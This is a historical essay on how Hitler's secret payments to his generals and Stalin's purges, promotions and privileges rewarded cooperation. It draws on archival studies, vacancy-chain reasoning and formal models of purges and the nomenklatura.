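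Leeb received the cheque and did not protest again. Another volume in the same Bundesarchiv series records his purchase of forest between 1941 and 1944. The forest was in Bavaria and valued at RM 638,000, and the state paid for it. Most of the generals' estates lay in the east, and their owners lost them in 1945, but Leeb's family still had the forest when Ueberschär and Vogel wrote.

Goda presents Leeb as typical of officers whose greed overcame their moral disgust. Schmundt evidently thought that a reminder would help, and this is good evidence of what the payments were for. It is less certain that Leeb needed one. On 8 July 1941, two months before his birthday, he wrote in his diary that the army had no influence over the killings and could only keep its distance. He had also agreed with a subordinate that shooting was the wrong method, and noted that sterilizing Jewish men would be the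 surest one. He therefore had little disgust for the money to overcome, and it may only have confirmed his earlier decision to stay silent.

### Would they have obeyed anyway?

Most senior officers had reasons to serve Hitler before he paid them anything. They wanted a large army, revenge for the defeat of 1918 and territory in the east, and many shared his hatred of Communism and of Jews. They had also sworn an oath to him personally. They might therefore have served him without the gifts.

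Goda replies that the gifts went especially to commanders who had doubts. He notes that Leeb, Raeder and Rundstedt, who all criticized Hitler's conduct of the war, got more than committed Nazis such as Walter Model, Ferdinand Schörner and Karl Dönitz. Hitler would probably not have paid the doubters most if he was paying for something he already had.

Age probably explains part of the difference, however. Hitler usually gave the large cheques on a sixtieth or sixty-fifth birthday, and Leeb, Raeder and Rundstedt all turned 65 between December 1940 and September 1941. Model, Schörner and Dönitz were born in 1891 and 1892 and did not reach sixty before the regime fell.

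Historians also have difficulty finding senior commanders who were not paid. According to Scheben, there is no evidence that any of these officers refused Hitler's presents, so there is no group of refusers to compare with those who accepted. Most of the active military plotters were colonels and junior generals, too low in rank for the monthly payment, which fits Goda's argument. But they were also younger, and Hitler had promoted few of them to posts where he needed to trust them, so historians cannot tell from their rank what effect the money had.

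Defenders of the generals can also point to precedent. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, parliament voted Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, 200,000 thalers to buy an estate. Wilhelm I gave Bismarck a forest near Hamburg. Ueberschär and Vogel accept that Hitler was reviving an old custom, but they point out that the monarchy rewarded a particular service with great ceremony, while Hitler kept his gifts as confidential as possible, seldom tied them to a victory, and gave more of them in 1942 and 1943, when the war was going badly. The sociologist Diego Gambetta objects to the word bribery for a different reason. A bribe needs a third party who pays an agent to betray his employer, whereas Hitler was paying his own generals to do their job. Gambetta would call the payments selective incentives, in Olson's sense.

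An early gift, made openly, shows the limits of the method. In a speech in February 1935, August von Mackensen, a hero of the First World War, criticized the murder of General Kurt von Schleicher, a former chancellor. Later that year Hitler gave Mackensen an estate of 1,250 hectares. Mackensen remained broadly loyal, but in February 1940 he told Brauchitsch that the army had disgraced itself by its massacres in Poland. Hitler came to regard him as unreliable but let him keep the land.

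### How secrecy could strengthen the hold

An officer had a legal claim to his salary, but he received Hitler's payments only as long as Hitler was pleased with him. A field marshal of sixty who expected to live to seventy-five stood to lose RM 720,000 in future payments. Money he had already received gave Hitler less hold over him, except as a sign that more might follow.

Secrecy could add to this hold. Prussian officers prided themselves on modest service, and many looked down on the Nazi leaders as upstarts. If the newspapers had announced every cheque, some officers might have refused the money to protect their reputations. Once an officer had accepted a secret cheque, he had something to hide from his colleagues and from soldiers who cleared mines for an extra mark a day. By breaking with Hitler, he risked his good name as well as his income. The regime's defeat would also open its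 files, which gave him a reason to want it to survive, although he might fear exposure without doing anything more for Hitler.

The generals' memoirs suggest that they felt this shame. Scheben reports that most never mention the gifts, and that the rest play them down or say that Hitler pressed the money on them. But there is little sign that Hitler ever threatened to expose anyone. Exposure would have embarrassed him too, since his propaganda presented him as a leader who wanted nothing for himself or his circle. The generals' fear of losing the money is much better documented, in Bock's question to Schmundt and the letters about bank accounts.

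### Kluge's cheque

In October 1942 Hitler gave Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, who commanded Army Group Centre on the eastern front, RM 250,000 for his sixtieth birthday. Some accounts double the sum and include a promise that the Treasury would pay for improvements to his estate. Scheben says that Kluge understood what Hitler wanted in return and took the money anyway.

Some of Kluge's own staff were planning to kill Hitler, including his operations officer, Henning von Tresckow. Another was Fabian von Schlabrendorff, a lawyer whom Tresckow had brought on to the staff, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Fabian von Schlabrendorff*. In Schlabrendorff's postwar account, Tresckow found out about the cheque and used it to press Kluge towards the conspiracy. If that is true, the secret gave the plotters, as well as Hitler, a hold over Kluge. Christian Gerlach and other historians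 have questioned how far to trust the survivors of this group, whose memoirs often have no independent corroboration.

Tresckow and Schlabrendorff put a bomb on Hitler's aircraft on 13 March 1943, after his visit to Kluge's headquarters, but it failed to explode. According to the survivors, Kluge forbade his officers to shoot Hitler during the visit. He did not report them. On 20 July 1944, when he was commanding in the west, he refused to support the plotters in Paris once he knew Hitler was alive. Hitler replaced him in August, and Kluge killed himself on the way back to Germany.

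Even after receiving the cheque, Kluge did not have Tresckow arrested, though a loyal commander would have done so. The money may have helped to keep him from joining the plot, but he had other reasons to hesitate, including his oath and the fear of a civil war with the SS. He drew back for good only when the coup had plainly failed. Witzleben had received the same RM 4,000 a month, but he agreed to take command of the armed forces if Hitler died. The People's Court sentenced him to death on 8 August 1944, and he was hanged the same day.

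## Promotion into posts emptied by purges

Stalin purged most of his senior commanders, while Hitler kept most of his and paid them extra. According to *The Anatomy of the Great Terror* (Zakharov and Sonin, 2025), 131 of the 153 Soviet officers who held the rank of corps commander or higher in 1936 went to prison or died at the hands of the state in the purge that followed. Each successor gained the salary and rank that came with the post, and usually a better flat, and the state paid him no more than it had paid his predecessor.

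### One arrest, several promotions

If the police arrest the director of a steelworks, the chief engineer can become director, a shop head can become chief engineer, and a young engineer can take over the shop. One arrest then produces three promotions and opens the young engineer's old job to a graduate. The sociologist Harrison White called such a sequence a vacancy chain in *Chains of Opportunity* (1970), which traced the moves of American clergymen from parish to parish.

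Arresting a senior manager sets off a longer chain of promotions than arresting a junior one, because each person promoted leaves a post to fill. If the police take 10 directors, 30 chief engineers and 60 shop heads from a group of factories, the directors' arrests lead to 30 promotions, the chief engineers' to 60 and the shop heads' to 60, for a total of 150 promotions from 100 arrests. The ministry can also cut a chain short by appointing a graduate directly as director, so that one man rises three steps instead of three men rising one step each.

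A purge removes experienced people and leaves everybody in the chain of promotions new to his job. A growing economy can open posts without that loss, since a new factory needs a director even if nobody has been removed. The Soviet Union purged its officials and expanded its economy within the same ten years, which makes it hard to say how many people owed their rise to the purge.

A vacant post is also a reward only loosely tied to what the recipient has done. A young engineer who took over a shop after the director's arrest may have had nothing to do with the arrest, and he would have gained just as much if he had liked the man. The post becomes a selective incentive in Olson's sense only when those making the appointment choose candidates for their cooperation, or when someone denounces his superior in the hope of replacing him.

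### Workers at engineering school

The Soviet government began training the people who later replaced the purged officials nearly ten years before the purge. Fitzpatrick (1979), in *Stalin and the Making of a New Elite, 1928-1939*, describes a party that ran factories it did not understand. In 1927 fewer than 1 percent of its members had finished higher education, and in 1928 Soviet industry employed 138 Communist engineers. A typical director was a former worker who signed the documents his non-Communist engineers gave him.

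In the spring of 1928 the state tried a group of mining engineers from the Shakhty district for sabotage. Stalin concluded that the Communists in charge had let their experts fool them, and that the party needed experts of its own. Over the next four years the party and the trade unions picked nearly 20,000 workers and Communists for engineering and other colleges, and the party sent another 8,000 members to military academies. These recruits and the much larger number who followed them were the *vydvizhentsy*, people the regime picked for training and promotion.

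Most students were not picked by name, and the state could hardly have forced them all to stay. To get a better job later, a worker of twenty-five who went to college gave up his wage for a stipend, lived in a crowded dormitory away from his family and struggled with books he was badly prepared for. But Fitzpatrick dates the rush into technical schools to the winter of 1929–30, and she suggests that the alternatives partly explain it. A young Communist who stayed at the factory might be sent to a village to take grain from peasants, or to a remote building site such as Magnitogorsk.

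By the end of the first Five-Year Plan, about 150,000 workers and Communists were in higher education. Managers also promoted some 140,000 workers directly from the factory floor to responsible posts between 1928 and 1933, and at least a million and a half people left manual work for office jobs or full-time study. Hardly any of them replaced someone who had been killed, because industry was growing fast enough to need them all.

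### The graduates of 1937 and 1938

Most of the students graduated between 1935 and 1937. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, wanted new engineers to start as assistant foremen and work their way up. He killed himself in February 1937. In the following months the police arrested large numbers of factory directors and party secretaries, and the graduates no longer had to wait for promotion.

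One Old Bolshevik, the director of a large arms factory, travelled to Moscow with a junior engineer who was about to replace him. The director spoke only to ask the engineer's age and, on learning that he would soon be thirty-three, to say that it was "a good age".

In March 1938 newspapers carried on their front pages a decision by the Central Committee and the government assigning the latest 12,520 graduates to jobs. More than 2,000 of them skipped the middle ranks and went directly into very responsible jobs. Of the graduates, 482 became directors, chief engineers or their deputies in industry, and 131 took leading posts in regional governments and party committees.

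Some men rose very quickly. Aleksei Kosygin graduated from a textile institute in 1935, was running a big mill two years later and became minister for the whole textile industry in 1939, at thirty-five. Nikolai Patolichev finished his degree in 1937 and took charge of the party in Yaroslavl province in 1939. The party had sent him to a rubber works that repeated arrests had thrown into chaos, where he took the risk of protesting against further arrests, and he did not rise by denouncing people. Fitzpatrick warns that such men were the most successful of the group, but some of its members remained prominent for forty years.

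| Leading body | Members who entered higher education as adults in 1928–32 |
|---|---|
| Central Committee, 1939 | at least 20 of 138 |
| Central Committee, 1952, full members | 36% of those whose schooling is known |
| Ministers and deputy ministers, 1952 | half of the 115 whose schooling is known |
| Politburo, 1979, full members | 7 of 14 |

### Stalin's half a million

Stalin told the party congress in March 1939 that the party had promoted more than 500,000 young Bolsheviks and sympathizers to leading posts over the past five years. He did not say which posts he was counting.

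The best check is a survey that Gosplan, the state planning agency, made for the government's own use in January 1941. It covered "leading cadres and specialists" and recorded when those with degrees had graduated.

| Year of graduation | All graduates | In the 1941 survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–32 | 170,000 | 152,000 | 89% |
| 1933–37 | 370,000 | 266,000 | 72% |

These graduates total 418,000. The survey left out the army, the security police and the party's own offices, and the table leaves out people who had risen without a degree, so Stalin's total is possible. But the category included specialists as well as managers, and an ordinary plant engineer counted as a specialist. A similar survey in November 1933 found just over 800,000 such people in the entire country. Half a million new appointments would be hard to believe if Stalin had meant only positions of command.

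Fitzpatrick concludes from the 1941 figures that the great majority of the graduates survived the purge and gained from it. The figures are better evidence of survival than of gain, since they don't show what post a person held in 1936 or whether his predecessor was a victim of the purge. A historian could find this out by using personnel files to trace the predecessors of a sample of new managers. Often the predecessor had himself been promoted, so the historian would have to follow the chain of promotions to an arrest or a newly created job.

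### Did Stalin purge in order to promote?

Historians who accept that a new elite rose with the purge still disagree about how the two were connected. *Stalin, the Great Purge, and Russian History* (Shatz, 1984) sets out three possibilities. Stalin may have planned the replacement from 1928. He may have trained a new elite for its own sake and later found that he could do without the old one. Or, as J. Arch Getty has argued, the purge may have had other causes and only hastened a change that would have come anyway.

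Fitzpatrick's view is close to the second. She rejects a master plan, though she thinks Stalin may already have seen a great turnover of officials as one possibility in 1928. Trained successors made the purge less risky in 1937 than it would have been five years earlier. The graduates were also on average only about ten years younger than the officials above them, so they would have had to wait a long time for the top jobs. If Stalin wanted his engineers in charge, he had a motive for removing their seniors, but this is inferred from his interests, and no document records that he reasoned this way.

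Rigby (1983), in *Stalin*, makes it less likely that Stalin planned the purges to make room for younger followers. He tested the common belief that Stalin constantly discarded his oldest followers in favour of younger ones. The purge removed four-fifths of the Central Committee elected in 1934. But 22.5 percent of the full members kept their seats in 1939, compared with about 10 percent of the candidate members, who were generally younger and more junior. Full members of the Politburo had a better than even chance of keeping their seats. Only 8 percent remained of those who had first joined the committee in 1930 and kept their places in 1934. Molotov, Kaganovich, Voroshilov, Andreev and Mikoyan had joined Stalin's circle by the early 1920s, and thirty years later all five were still in his Politburo.

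Stalin spared the most senior men, which suggests that clearing the way for new people was not his main aim. Rigby thinks he wanted to destroy wavering supporters and frighten everyone else. He writes that those who stepped into "dead men's shoes" fully understood what was expected of them.

About 116 members of the 1939 committee had not sat on the previous one. Fitzpatrick's twenty include Nikita Khrushchev, who had, so at least nineteen of the newcomers, or about one in six, had entered college as adults under the first Five-Year Plan. The purge therefore emptied many more places at this level than these graduates filled. The graduates probably mattered much more lower down, where the vacant posts required engineering training.

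The openings at the top also came only once. Of the full members elected in 1939, 61 percent still had their seats in 1952, an average loss of less than 3 percent a year. Rigby calculates that the annual loss was four times as high in the later Khrushchev years. A talented engineer who graduated in 1948 found the posts above him held by people in their forties who did not intend to leave.

Shatz objects to calling these people a "new class", a label that the Yugoslav dissident Milovan Djilas made popular. A ruling class in Marx's sense owns property and passes it on. Soviet officials owned no stocks or bonds, and Leon Trotsky had already pointed out that they could not leave their positions to their children. The promoted engineer's reward was therefore the use of a post that the party could take back.

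Shatz thinks the newcomers differed from the old elite more in education and manners than in income, and that they saw Stalin as a practical leader of their own kind. He does not consider them mere careerists. Petro Grigorenko, who later became a general and then a dissident, recalled leaving his village for a technical school because he wanted to build industry and so combat backward agriculture. He went on to study construction engineering at an institute in Kharkov, which opened a career to him. Belief and ambition could both have led him to this choice, so the choice itself is not evidence for one over the other.

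### Which generals Stalin removed

The Red Army had a fixed set of ranks and kept good records of who held them, which makes the vacancy chain unusually easy to trace. The following calculations use counts from Zakharov and Sonin and assume that the army kept the same number of places at each level and filled each vacancy from the level directly below.

| Rank in 1936 | Officers | Shot, imprisoned or dead in custody | Known to have escaped this | Places to fill |
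|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corps commander and above | 153 | 131 | 20 | 131 |
| Division commander | 455 | 274 | 166 | 405 |
| Brigade commander | 1,236 | 566 | 560 | 971 |

Filling the 131 places at the top would have taken nearly four out of five of the surviving division commanders. Replacing them and the 274 victims of their rank would have taken 72 percent of the surviving brigade commanders. In all, 971 removals would have led to 1,507 promotions, bringing 971 colonels and more junior officers into the generals' ranks. In reality the army more than tripled in size between 1937 and June 1941, so it needed still more commanders, and some officers would have risen quickly even without a purge. Some vacancies were for doctors, judges or engineers, whom an infantry colonel could not replace.

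Zakharov and Sonin collected the biographies of 1,844 of these officers and compared victims with survivors. Rank, origin and foreign contacts all affected the risk. Latvians had about a 90 percent probability of becoming victims, compared with 53 percent for ethnic Russians. Officers who had visited Germany on official business were about 13 percentage points more likely to become victims than otherwise similar men. Veterans of the First Cavalry Army, whose old commanders were close to Stalin, were about 12 points less likely.

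Surprisingly, among officers of the same rank and background, being ten years younger raised the probability of repression by about 14 to 17 percentage points. The probability was 66 percent for a man of forty and 38 percent for a man of sixty. Zakharov and Sonin infer that Stalin targeted the most competent officers. If an army promotes people for both merit and length of service, a man who becomes a general at forty should be more able than one who becomes a general at sixty. Officers who had held higher ranks in the tsar's army were also at greater risk, which Zakharov and Sonin interpret as further evidence that Stalin targeted competence.

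Of the 1,107 generals in service when Germany invaded, about a third gained a higher rank during the war. The chance of promotion was nearly two percentage points higher for each year younger a general was. Youth, which had been dangerous for an officer in 1937, apparently helped him when the state needed to win battles.

The argument rests heavily on age as a measure of ability. Zakharov and Sonin themselves suggest that young generals may also have been distrusted because young men are more inclined to take part in revolts. Other signs of competence fit the argument less well. Officers who had won the Order of the Red Banner by 1926 were no more likely to be victims than other officers, and advanced military education raised the risk only slightly, with an uncertain estimate. Early promotion in the 1920s could also reflect connections or a lucky posting in the Civil War.

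The wartime evidence is weaker still as an explanation of the defeats of 1941. Zakharov and Sonin present it as a finding about the first year of the war, but they count promotions until May 1945. Any army in a long war may prefer generals with stamina, and generals of sixty have less room for promotion. Older men also received more of some decorations, including the Order of Lenin. Zakharov and Sonin call the link between purge and defeat correlational, and showing more than that would require comparing units that had lost more commanders with units that had lost fewer.

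They found that an officer whose immediate superior or subordinate fell victim was hardly more likely to fall victim himself. They take this as a sign that Stalin was striking in advance at possible plotters, since arrests following up a known conspiracy would have clustered around the conspirators. For the survivors, it meant that vacancies were spread across the army. A regimental commander whose division commander disappeared usually escaped the purge himself and was left one rung below an empty post.

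### What a purge does to those who remain

A purge can change how hard people work even if they never get anyone else's job. Montagnes and Wolton (2019) model this in *Mass Purges*. Each official works on a task that succeeds or fails, and his effort determines the probability of success. The ruler sees only the outcomes, then decides what share of the successful officials and what share of the unsuccessful ones to remove.

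Let s be the probability that the ruler removes an official who has succeeded, and f the probability that he removes one who has failed. Let v be the official's own satisfaction in success, which is high for a believer, W what it is worth to him to keep the post, and L the harm that a purged official suffers on top of losing it. Effort costs him more the harder he tries. The effort that suits him best is then

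e = (1 − s)v + (f − s)(W + L).

The first term is belief, which counts for less if he may not be there to enjoy his success. The second is the appeal of the post and the fear of punishment, multiplied by how much his performance affects his safety. The results below use invented values of 0.2 for v, 0.3 for W and 0.2 for L.

| Whom the ruler removes | Probability of success | Share of officials removed |
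|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% | 0% |
| 40% of those who fail | 40% | 24% |
| Everyone who fails | 70% | 30% |
| Everyone who fails and 30% of those who succeed | 49% | 66% |
| 40% of all, whatever they did | 12% | 40% |

Removing more officials raises effort as long as the ruler removes only those who failed. Once he also removes successful officials, people try less hard, and in the last row they do worse than with no purge at all. The share removed is therefore a poor guide to what a purge achieves. One of the main results of *Mass Purges* is that this share does not rise steadily with violence. If the ruler removes everyone who fails and L rises from 0.2 to 0.4, success rises from 70 to 90 percent, so the share removed falls from 30 to 10 percent. Montagnes and Wolton find that harsher punishment always improves performance, and that in the most violent purges success does not guarantee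 safety.

Each official's effort also depends on everybody else's. An earlier version, *Mass Purges* (2016), calls this the pool size effect. Suppose the ruler means to replace 20 officials out of 100. If 50 fail, each of them has a 40 percent risk of removal. If the others work harder and only 25 fail, the risk is 80 percent, so officials have more reason to work hard when their colleagues do.

Harsh purges are worse at choosing people because L adds the same amount to the effort of a believer and of a careerist, which makes the two harder to tell apart. If 60 percent of 50 believers and 40 percent of 50 careerists succeed, believers make up 60 percent of the successful. If terror raises the two rates to 90 and 70 percent, the believers' share falls to 56 percent. Montagnes and Wolton find that more violence improves the selection of officials only when violence is low. In a later model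 of campaigns against corruption, Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath (2025, *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?*) find that if the ruler can detect corruption so easily that nobody steals during the campaign, the purge always leaves a larger share of corrupt officials in the system.

The Great Terror fits the model only in part. The model assumes that an official can improve his chances by working harder, so that f is well above s. But Red Army officers were at risk mostly because of things they could no longer change, such as their age, Latvian parents or a trip to Germany in 1929. For a Latvian general, f and s were both close to 90 percent, so under the model he would have had little reason to do his job well. Effort probably mattered more in the factories, because the police treated missed targets as sabotage. Even there, several prominent directors in the Donbas coal and steel region hurried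 to finish engineering degrees in 1937, as Stalin had demanded, and were purged anyway.

### The openings of 1933 in Germany

The German dismissals of 1933 were narrower and did not threaten most people. The Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service of 7 April 1933 let the government dismiss officials of Jewish descent and those it considered politically unreliable. President Hindenburg insisted on exceptions for Jews who had fought at the front, lost a father or son in the First World War, or held their posts since before August 1914. The government had removed most of these officials by the end of 1935.

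Only 1 or 2 percent of civil servants lost their jobs under the law, so it opened few posts in the average office. Its effect was much greater in certain professions. The universities lost about a fifth of their teachers, and when a professor was replaced, a lecturer and an assistant might also move up. About one doctor in six was Jewish by the regime's definition. A decree of April 1933 barred most Jewish doctors who did not qualify for an exception from treating patients under the public health insurance, and in 1938 the government withdrew the licences of the rest. Jewish lawyers were treated in much the same way, although more than half of those in Prussia could at first go on practising.

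Young doctors and lawyers had struggled to make a living in the slump, and the exclusions brought them patients and clients. Przeworski's remark that repression can itself be a reward applies most clearly to them. Like the Soviet graduates, they benefited whether or not they had done anything to earn it. In the state service, by contrast, ministries came under pressure to find places for party veterans.

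Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, found that when large German corporations pushed out their senior Jewish managers, their share prices, dividends and returns fell and did not recover. The loss in market value came to about 1.8 percent of Germany's national product. Firms suffered most when they lost managers with a university education or strong connections to other companies.

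The successors could therefore take over their predecessors' offices and salaries at once, but not their contacts at the bank. Shareholders bore the loss, which a promoted deputy would hardly have noticed. His gain was small beside the damage, which suggests that such posts were an expensive way to reward people, if rewarding them was the purpose. In most firms the reward was probably a by-product of removing Jews.

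### Reward and fear from the same arrest

The three tests in the opening section require a moment when one reason for cooperating changed and the others did not. Purges seldom provide one. Taking over an arrested director's office gives an official both more to keep and more to fear. W and L appear only as a sum in the formula above, so his behavior is the same whichever of the two makes him work harder.

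The first test, comparing places that offered larger and smaller rewards, fails here because purges created both openings and fear. Survivors in a Soviet ministry that had lost half its staff to arrest had more chances of promotion than those in one that had lost a tenth, but they also had more cause for alarm, so either could explain greater obedience. The students who chose engineering school in 1930 are a clearer case, because the posts ahead of them came from new factories. Their choice shows that the prospect of advancement could motivate people before the mass arrests of Communists began, though some were also avoiding a winter in the villages.

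Germany in 1933 comes closer to a case without fear. The regime had said whom it meant to exclude, and a doctor who was neither Jewish nor on the left could take over a colleague's patients with little worry that he would be next. He acted from some mixture of self-interest and conviction. But only a few people could be said to have turned down such a reward, so there is little evidence for the second test, which depends on refusals.

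In June 1933 the pharmacologist Otto Krayer declined a chair at Düsseldorf because the state had dismissed its holder, Philipp Ellinger, as a Jew. He told the Prussian education ministry that he considered the dismissal an injustice. The ministry barred him from German universities, but nobody arrested him, and he went abroad and later taught at Harvard. His case suggests that his colleagues did not need to fear prison if they refused a dismissed man's chair. They may well have feared for their own posts, but that fear is hard to tell apart from the wish for a better one.

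## Soviet privileges that came and went with the post

The young engineers who took over Soviet factories in 1937 and 1938 got higher salaries, but they often gained more from the privileges that came with the post. A director might get a flat to himself, a car with a driver and the right to buy food in a shop closed to most people. If he lost the post, these privileges went to his successor.

### Why the right to buy was worth more than pay

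Money bought little in the Soviet Union of the early 1930s, so a pay rise was worth little. Sokolov (2021) explains that the state kept retail prices so low that demand exceeded supply. Shops with low prices soon sold out, while private traders, and later special state shops, charged several times as much.

In an invented example, two men each earn 200 roubles a month. One has a pass to a closed shop, where a month's meat, butter and cloth cost 100 roubles, while the other has to buy the same goods on the market for 400. The man with the pass has 100 roubles left after buying them. The other would need 500 roubles to live as well, so the pass is worth 300 roubles a month, which is more than either man's wage and would not show up in a wage survey.

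Such privileges mostly cost the state the revenue it could have earned by selling the goods for 400 roubles. It didn't have to raise anyone's salary or publish anything.

### Ranked rations

Bread rationing began in March 1929. Rationing became nationwide in 1931, and by the middle of that year people needed cards for manufactured goods as well. Osokina (1998), in *Une hiérarchie de la pauvreté* (a hierarchy of poverty), traces the system to forced industrialization, which disrupted the market and led the state to distribute goods itself, giving priority to industry. According to a summary of Osokina's *A hierarchy of consumption* (2020), the government "refused to feed everyone". Most peasants got no cards.

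Officials sorted towns and factories into four lists by their importance to industry. Within each list, industrial workers got more than office staff or dependants. From the spring of 1932 the central government guaranteed bread only to the top two lists, which covered about 40 percent of the people with cards and received 70 to 80 percent of the supplies. On those figures, a person on the top two lists got 3.5 to 6 times as much as a person on the other two.

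Children ranked low in this order. Marinenko, in *Все лучшее детям* ("all the best for the children", a Soviet slogan), found that officials in Siberia supplied children and teenagers from what was left after supplying industry, and that many lived half-starved.

Rations of this kind rewarded the job more than the person. A fitter in a new steel town ate better than a fitter in an old textile town, whatever either thought of Stalin. But the rations gave the state power over both workers. A decree of November 1932 required managers to dismiss anyone who missed a single day's work without good reason, and to take away his ration card and factory housing. In December another decree let large factories issue the cards themselves, so the managers who could dismiss a worker also controlled his family's food.

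Officials had their own closed shops and canteens, graded by rank. These often supplied goods that were ordinary by foreign standards, such as ham, butter and sound boots, but valuable because so few people could get them.

The government ended bread rationing on 1 January 1935 but brought rationing back during the war. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *End of Rationing* lists four main ration categories from 1941 to 1947: manual workers, white-collar workers, dependants and children under twelve.

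### Cars by petition

Motor vehicles were among the scarcest goods, and a commission made up of the head of the government, Vyacheslav Molotov, and his two deputies decided who got them. Most cars and lorries went to ministries and regions under quarterly plans, but anyone could also write to Molotov and ask for one. Lazarev and Gregory (2003), in *Commissars and cars*, collected 557 such requests from 1933, 92 percent of the surviving civilian requests.

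| Who asked | Share of vehicles under the plan | Share of requests | Share of vehicles granted on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 0.9% | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| Research institutions | 0.0% | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| Arts and media | 0.1% | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| Heavy industry | 17.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Timber and small-scale industry | 2.0% | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| Civil administration | 5.0% | 35.6% | 20.5% |

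If the shares refer to numbers of vehicles, a vehicle requested by a party office was about sixteen times as likely to be granted as one requested by the timber trade and small workshops.

Lazarev and Gregory found that the data fitted well with the explanation that Molotov gave vehicles to people whose loyalty mattered, much as an employer pays above the going rate in the hope of extra effort. The data did not fit well with the alternative they tested, that he sent vehicles where they would add most to output. Petitioners often sent detailed calculations of what a lorry would save, but an adviser underlined the name, the number of vehicles and sometimes the purpose, and seldom passed the calculations on.

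Molotov may have had practical reasons too. The party was setting up thousands of political offices in the countryside that year, and their staff needed transport. An overworked commission might also have relied on familiar names without meaning to buy anyone's loyalty. The files don't show whether the people who received vehicles in 1933 were more loyal in 1934.

Almost nobody received a car as private property. Even well-known writers such as Mikhail Prishvin had to explain that a car would help them gather material for their books. Recipients could therefore use a car for as long as their work justified it.

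### The end of equal pay

On 23 June 1931 Stalin told a meeting of industrial managers that levelling wages was a mistake. He argued that it gave unskilled workers no reason to learn a trade and led skilled ones to keep changing factories in search of better pay. He called it intolerable that a locomotive driver should earn no more than a copying clerk.

Since the Civil War the party had capped its members' earnings, so a Communist director could earn less than the non-party engineer who worked under him. The Politburo abolished the cap on 8 February 1932 but did not announce the decision, which may be why some accounts date the change later.

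Higher pay was not much of a reward while most goods were rationed. That changed as the state opened "commercial" shops, which sold to anyone at high prices. According to *New Times*, a New Statesman report from the end of bread rationing, these shops were by then selling 44 percent as much bread as people got on their ration cards. Their bread was much better, and people preferred it despite the price. The new single price was to be set between the old ration price and the commercial one. This made bread more expensive for low-paid workers, but people who earned bonuses could now spend them.

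In 1935 the state found a use for large bonuses. On the night of 30 August Aleksei Stakhanov, a miner in the Donbas coalfield, cut 102 tonnes of coal in one shift, about fourteen times his norm of seven. The mine's party organizer had planned the attempt with him, and two other men propped up the roof so that Stakhanov could cut without stopping.

Stakhanov earned about 200 roubles for his record shift instead of his usual 25 or 30. Before work began the next day, the mine's party committee awarded him another month's pay, a furnished flat with a telephone in housing meant for technical staff, reserved seats at the workers' club and a holiday at a resort. A miner could not have bought the flat or the telephone, whatever he earned, because the mine controlled the housing. Stakhanov later moved to Moscow, where he had a flat among the country's leaders and a seat in parliament. In 1957 the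 authorities sent him back to the Donbas.

Within weeks newspapers were praising "Stakhanovites" in every industry, and many of them received bonuses, gramophones or new flats. This was a selective incentive in Olson's sense, because the reward followed a result that officials could measure. But a record also required good tools, a prepared coalface and helpers, and managers decided who got those, so the rewards depended on the manager's choice as well as the worker's effort.

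### Posts on a list

The nomenklatura was a system of lists. From 1923 the party's Central Committee kept a list of posts that nobody could fill without its approval, and provincial and district committees kept their own. The lists covered ministers, party secretaries, factory directors, newspaper editors and heads of universities. The committee that approved an appointment could also cancel it. Lazarev (2007), in *Political labor market, government policy, and stability of a non-democratic regime*, calls the system practically the only way to advance.

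A person's privileges depended on how important his post was and which committee controlled it. Senior officials in Moscow bought food with coupons at a canteen that was officially for "therapeutic nutrition". They and their families went to clinics run by a separate department of the health ministry, and the state lent them dachas (country houses) outside the city.

In 1947 Stalin's government also began secretly paying senior officials a monthly supplement in an envelope, free of tax and party dues. For some it was worth more than their salary. The payments resembled those Hitler made to his generals, but they went to a whole tier of officials. Nikita Khrushchev ended the supplements in the mid-1950s.

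Researchers who tried to count the privileged in later decades got different totals because they counted different people. In his 1978 book *Privilege in the Soviet Union*, the sociologist Mervyn Matthews counted people with high pay and benefits to match, and put the elite at about 250,000, or 0.2 percent of the workforce. Michael Voslensky, a historian who had worked among Soviet officials before he left for the West, counted the holders of listed posts in *Nomenklatura* and arrived at about 750,000, or some three million with their families. Many of these post-holders were district officials whose privileges may have amounted to a better flat and a place in a better hospital.

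### What an official stood to lose

An official could save very little of the value of such benefits. Suppose he earns 400 roubles a month in salary and his pass, as before, is worth another 300. If the state paid him all 700 in cash and he saved 200 a month, he would have 24,000 roubles after ten years, which is ten years' wages for a worker earning 200 a month. He could then risk quarrelling with his superiors. But he cannot save canteen meals, so after ten years he is nearly as dependent as when he began.

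Lazarev (2003), in *Promotion Contracts and Support for the Soviet Regime*, also calls retirement "a gloomy prospect" for an official, especially one who cared about what his children would have. A Soviet minister's family had to leave the dacha, unlike Field Marshal Leeb's family, which kept the forest that Hitler had paid for.

In 1931 the government finished a huge block of flats for senior officials across the river from the Kremlin. The flats came with furniture that carried state inventory numbers. The historian Yuri Slezkine found in *The House of Government* that about 800 residents were driven out of their flats and accused of political crimes in the 1930s and 1940s. Other officials moved in, sometimes only for a few months.

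It's impossible to say whether officials in those years obeyed to keep their flats or to stay alive. The period after Stalin's death in 1953 is more informative, because officials who lost their posts seldom went to prison any more. The penalty for refusing, F, fell sharply while the privileges stayed. When the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in 1964, he received a pension and the use of a smaller dacha and a car. Officials still carried out instructions, which suggests that they did not need mortal fear to do so, though habit and belief could explain this as well as privilege could. Officials also had a reason to retire quietly, since those who did were treated more gently.

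### Working now for a post later

The privileges could influence people who did not yet have them. In Lazarev's model, the party's leaders reward loyal service with the chance of a post. An ambitious worker joins the party and takes on unpaid duties, such as supervising his workmates or informing on them. These duties make the other workers work harder, which benefits officials. After some years a few of the activists become officials, and the rest go back to being ordinary workers.

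Let d be how much a year of activist duty costs a person in time and dislike, measured in money. He serves for M years and then has a chance p of a post, which he keeps for N years. If O is an official's yearly income with privileges included and Y is a worker's, and if we ignore that people care less about distant gains, he volunteers when

M × d < p × N × (O − Y).

In the invented example, the official has 700 roubles a month and the worker 200, a gap of 6,000 a year. Suppose one activist in a hundred gets a post and keeps it for ten years. The chance of a post is then worth 600 roubles on average. Anyone who would give up a year of evenings for less than 600 roubles, or 50 a month, has a reason to join, even though the party pays nothing during that year.

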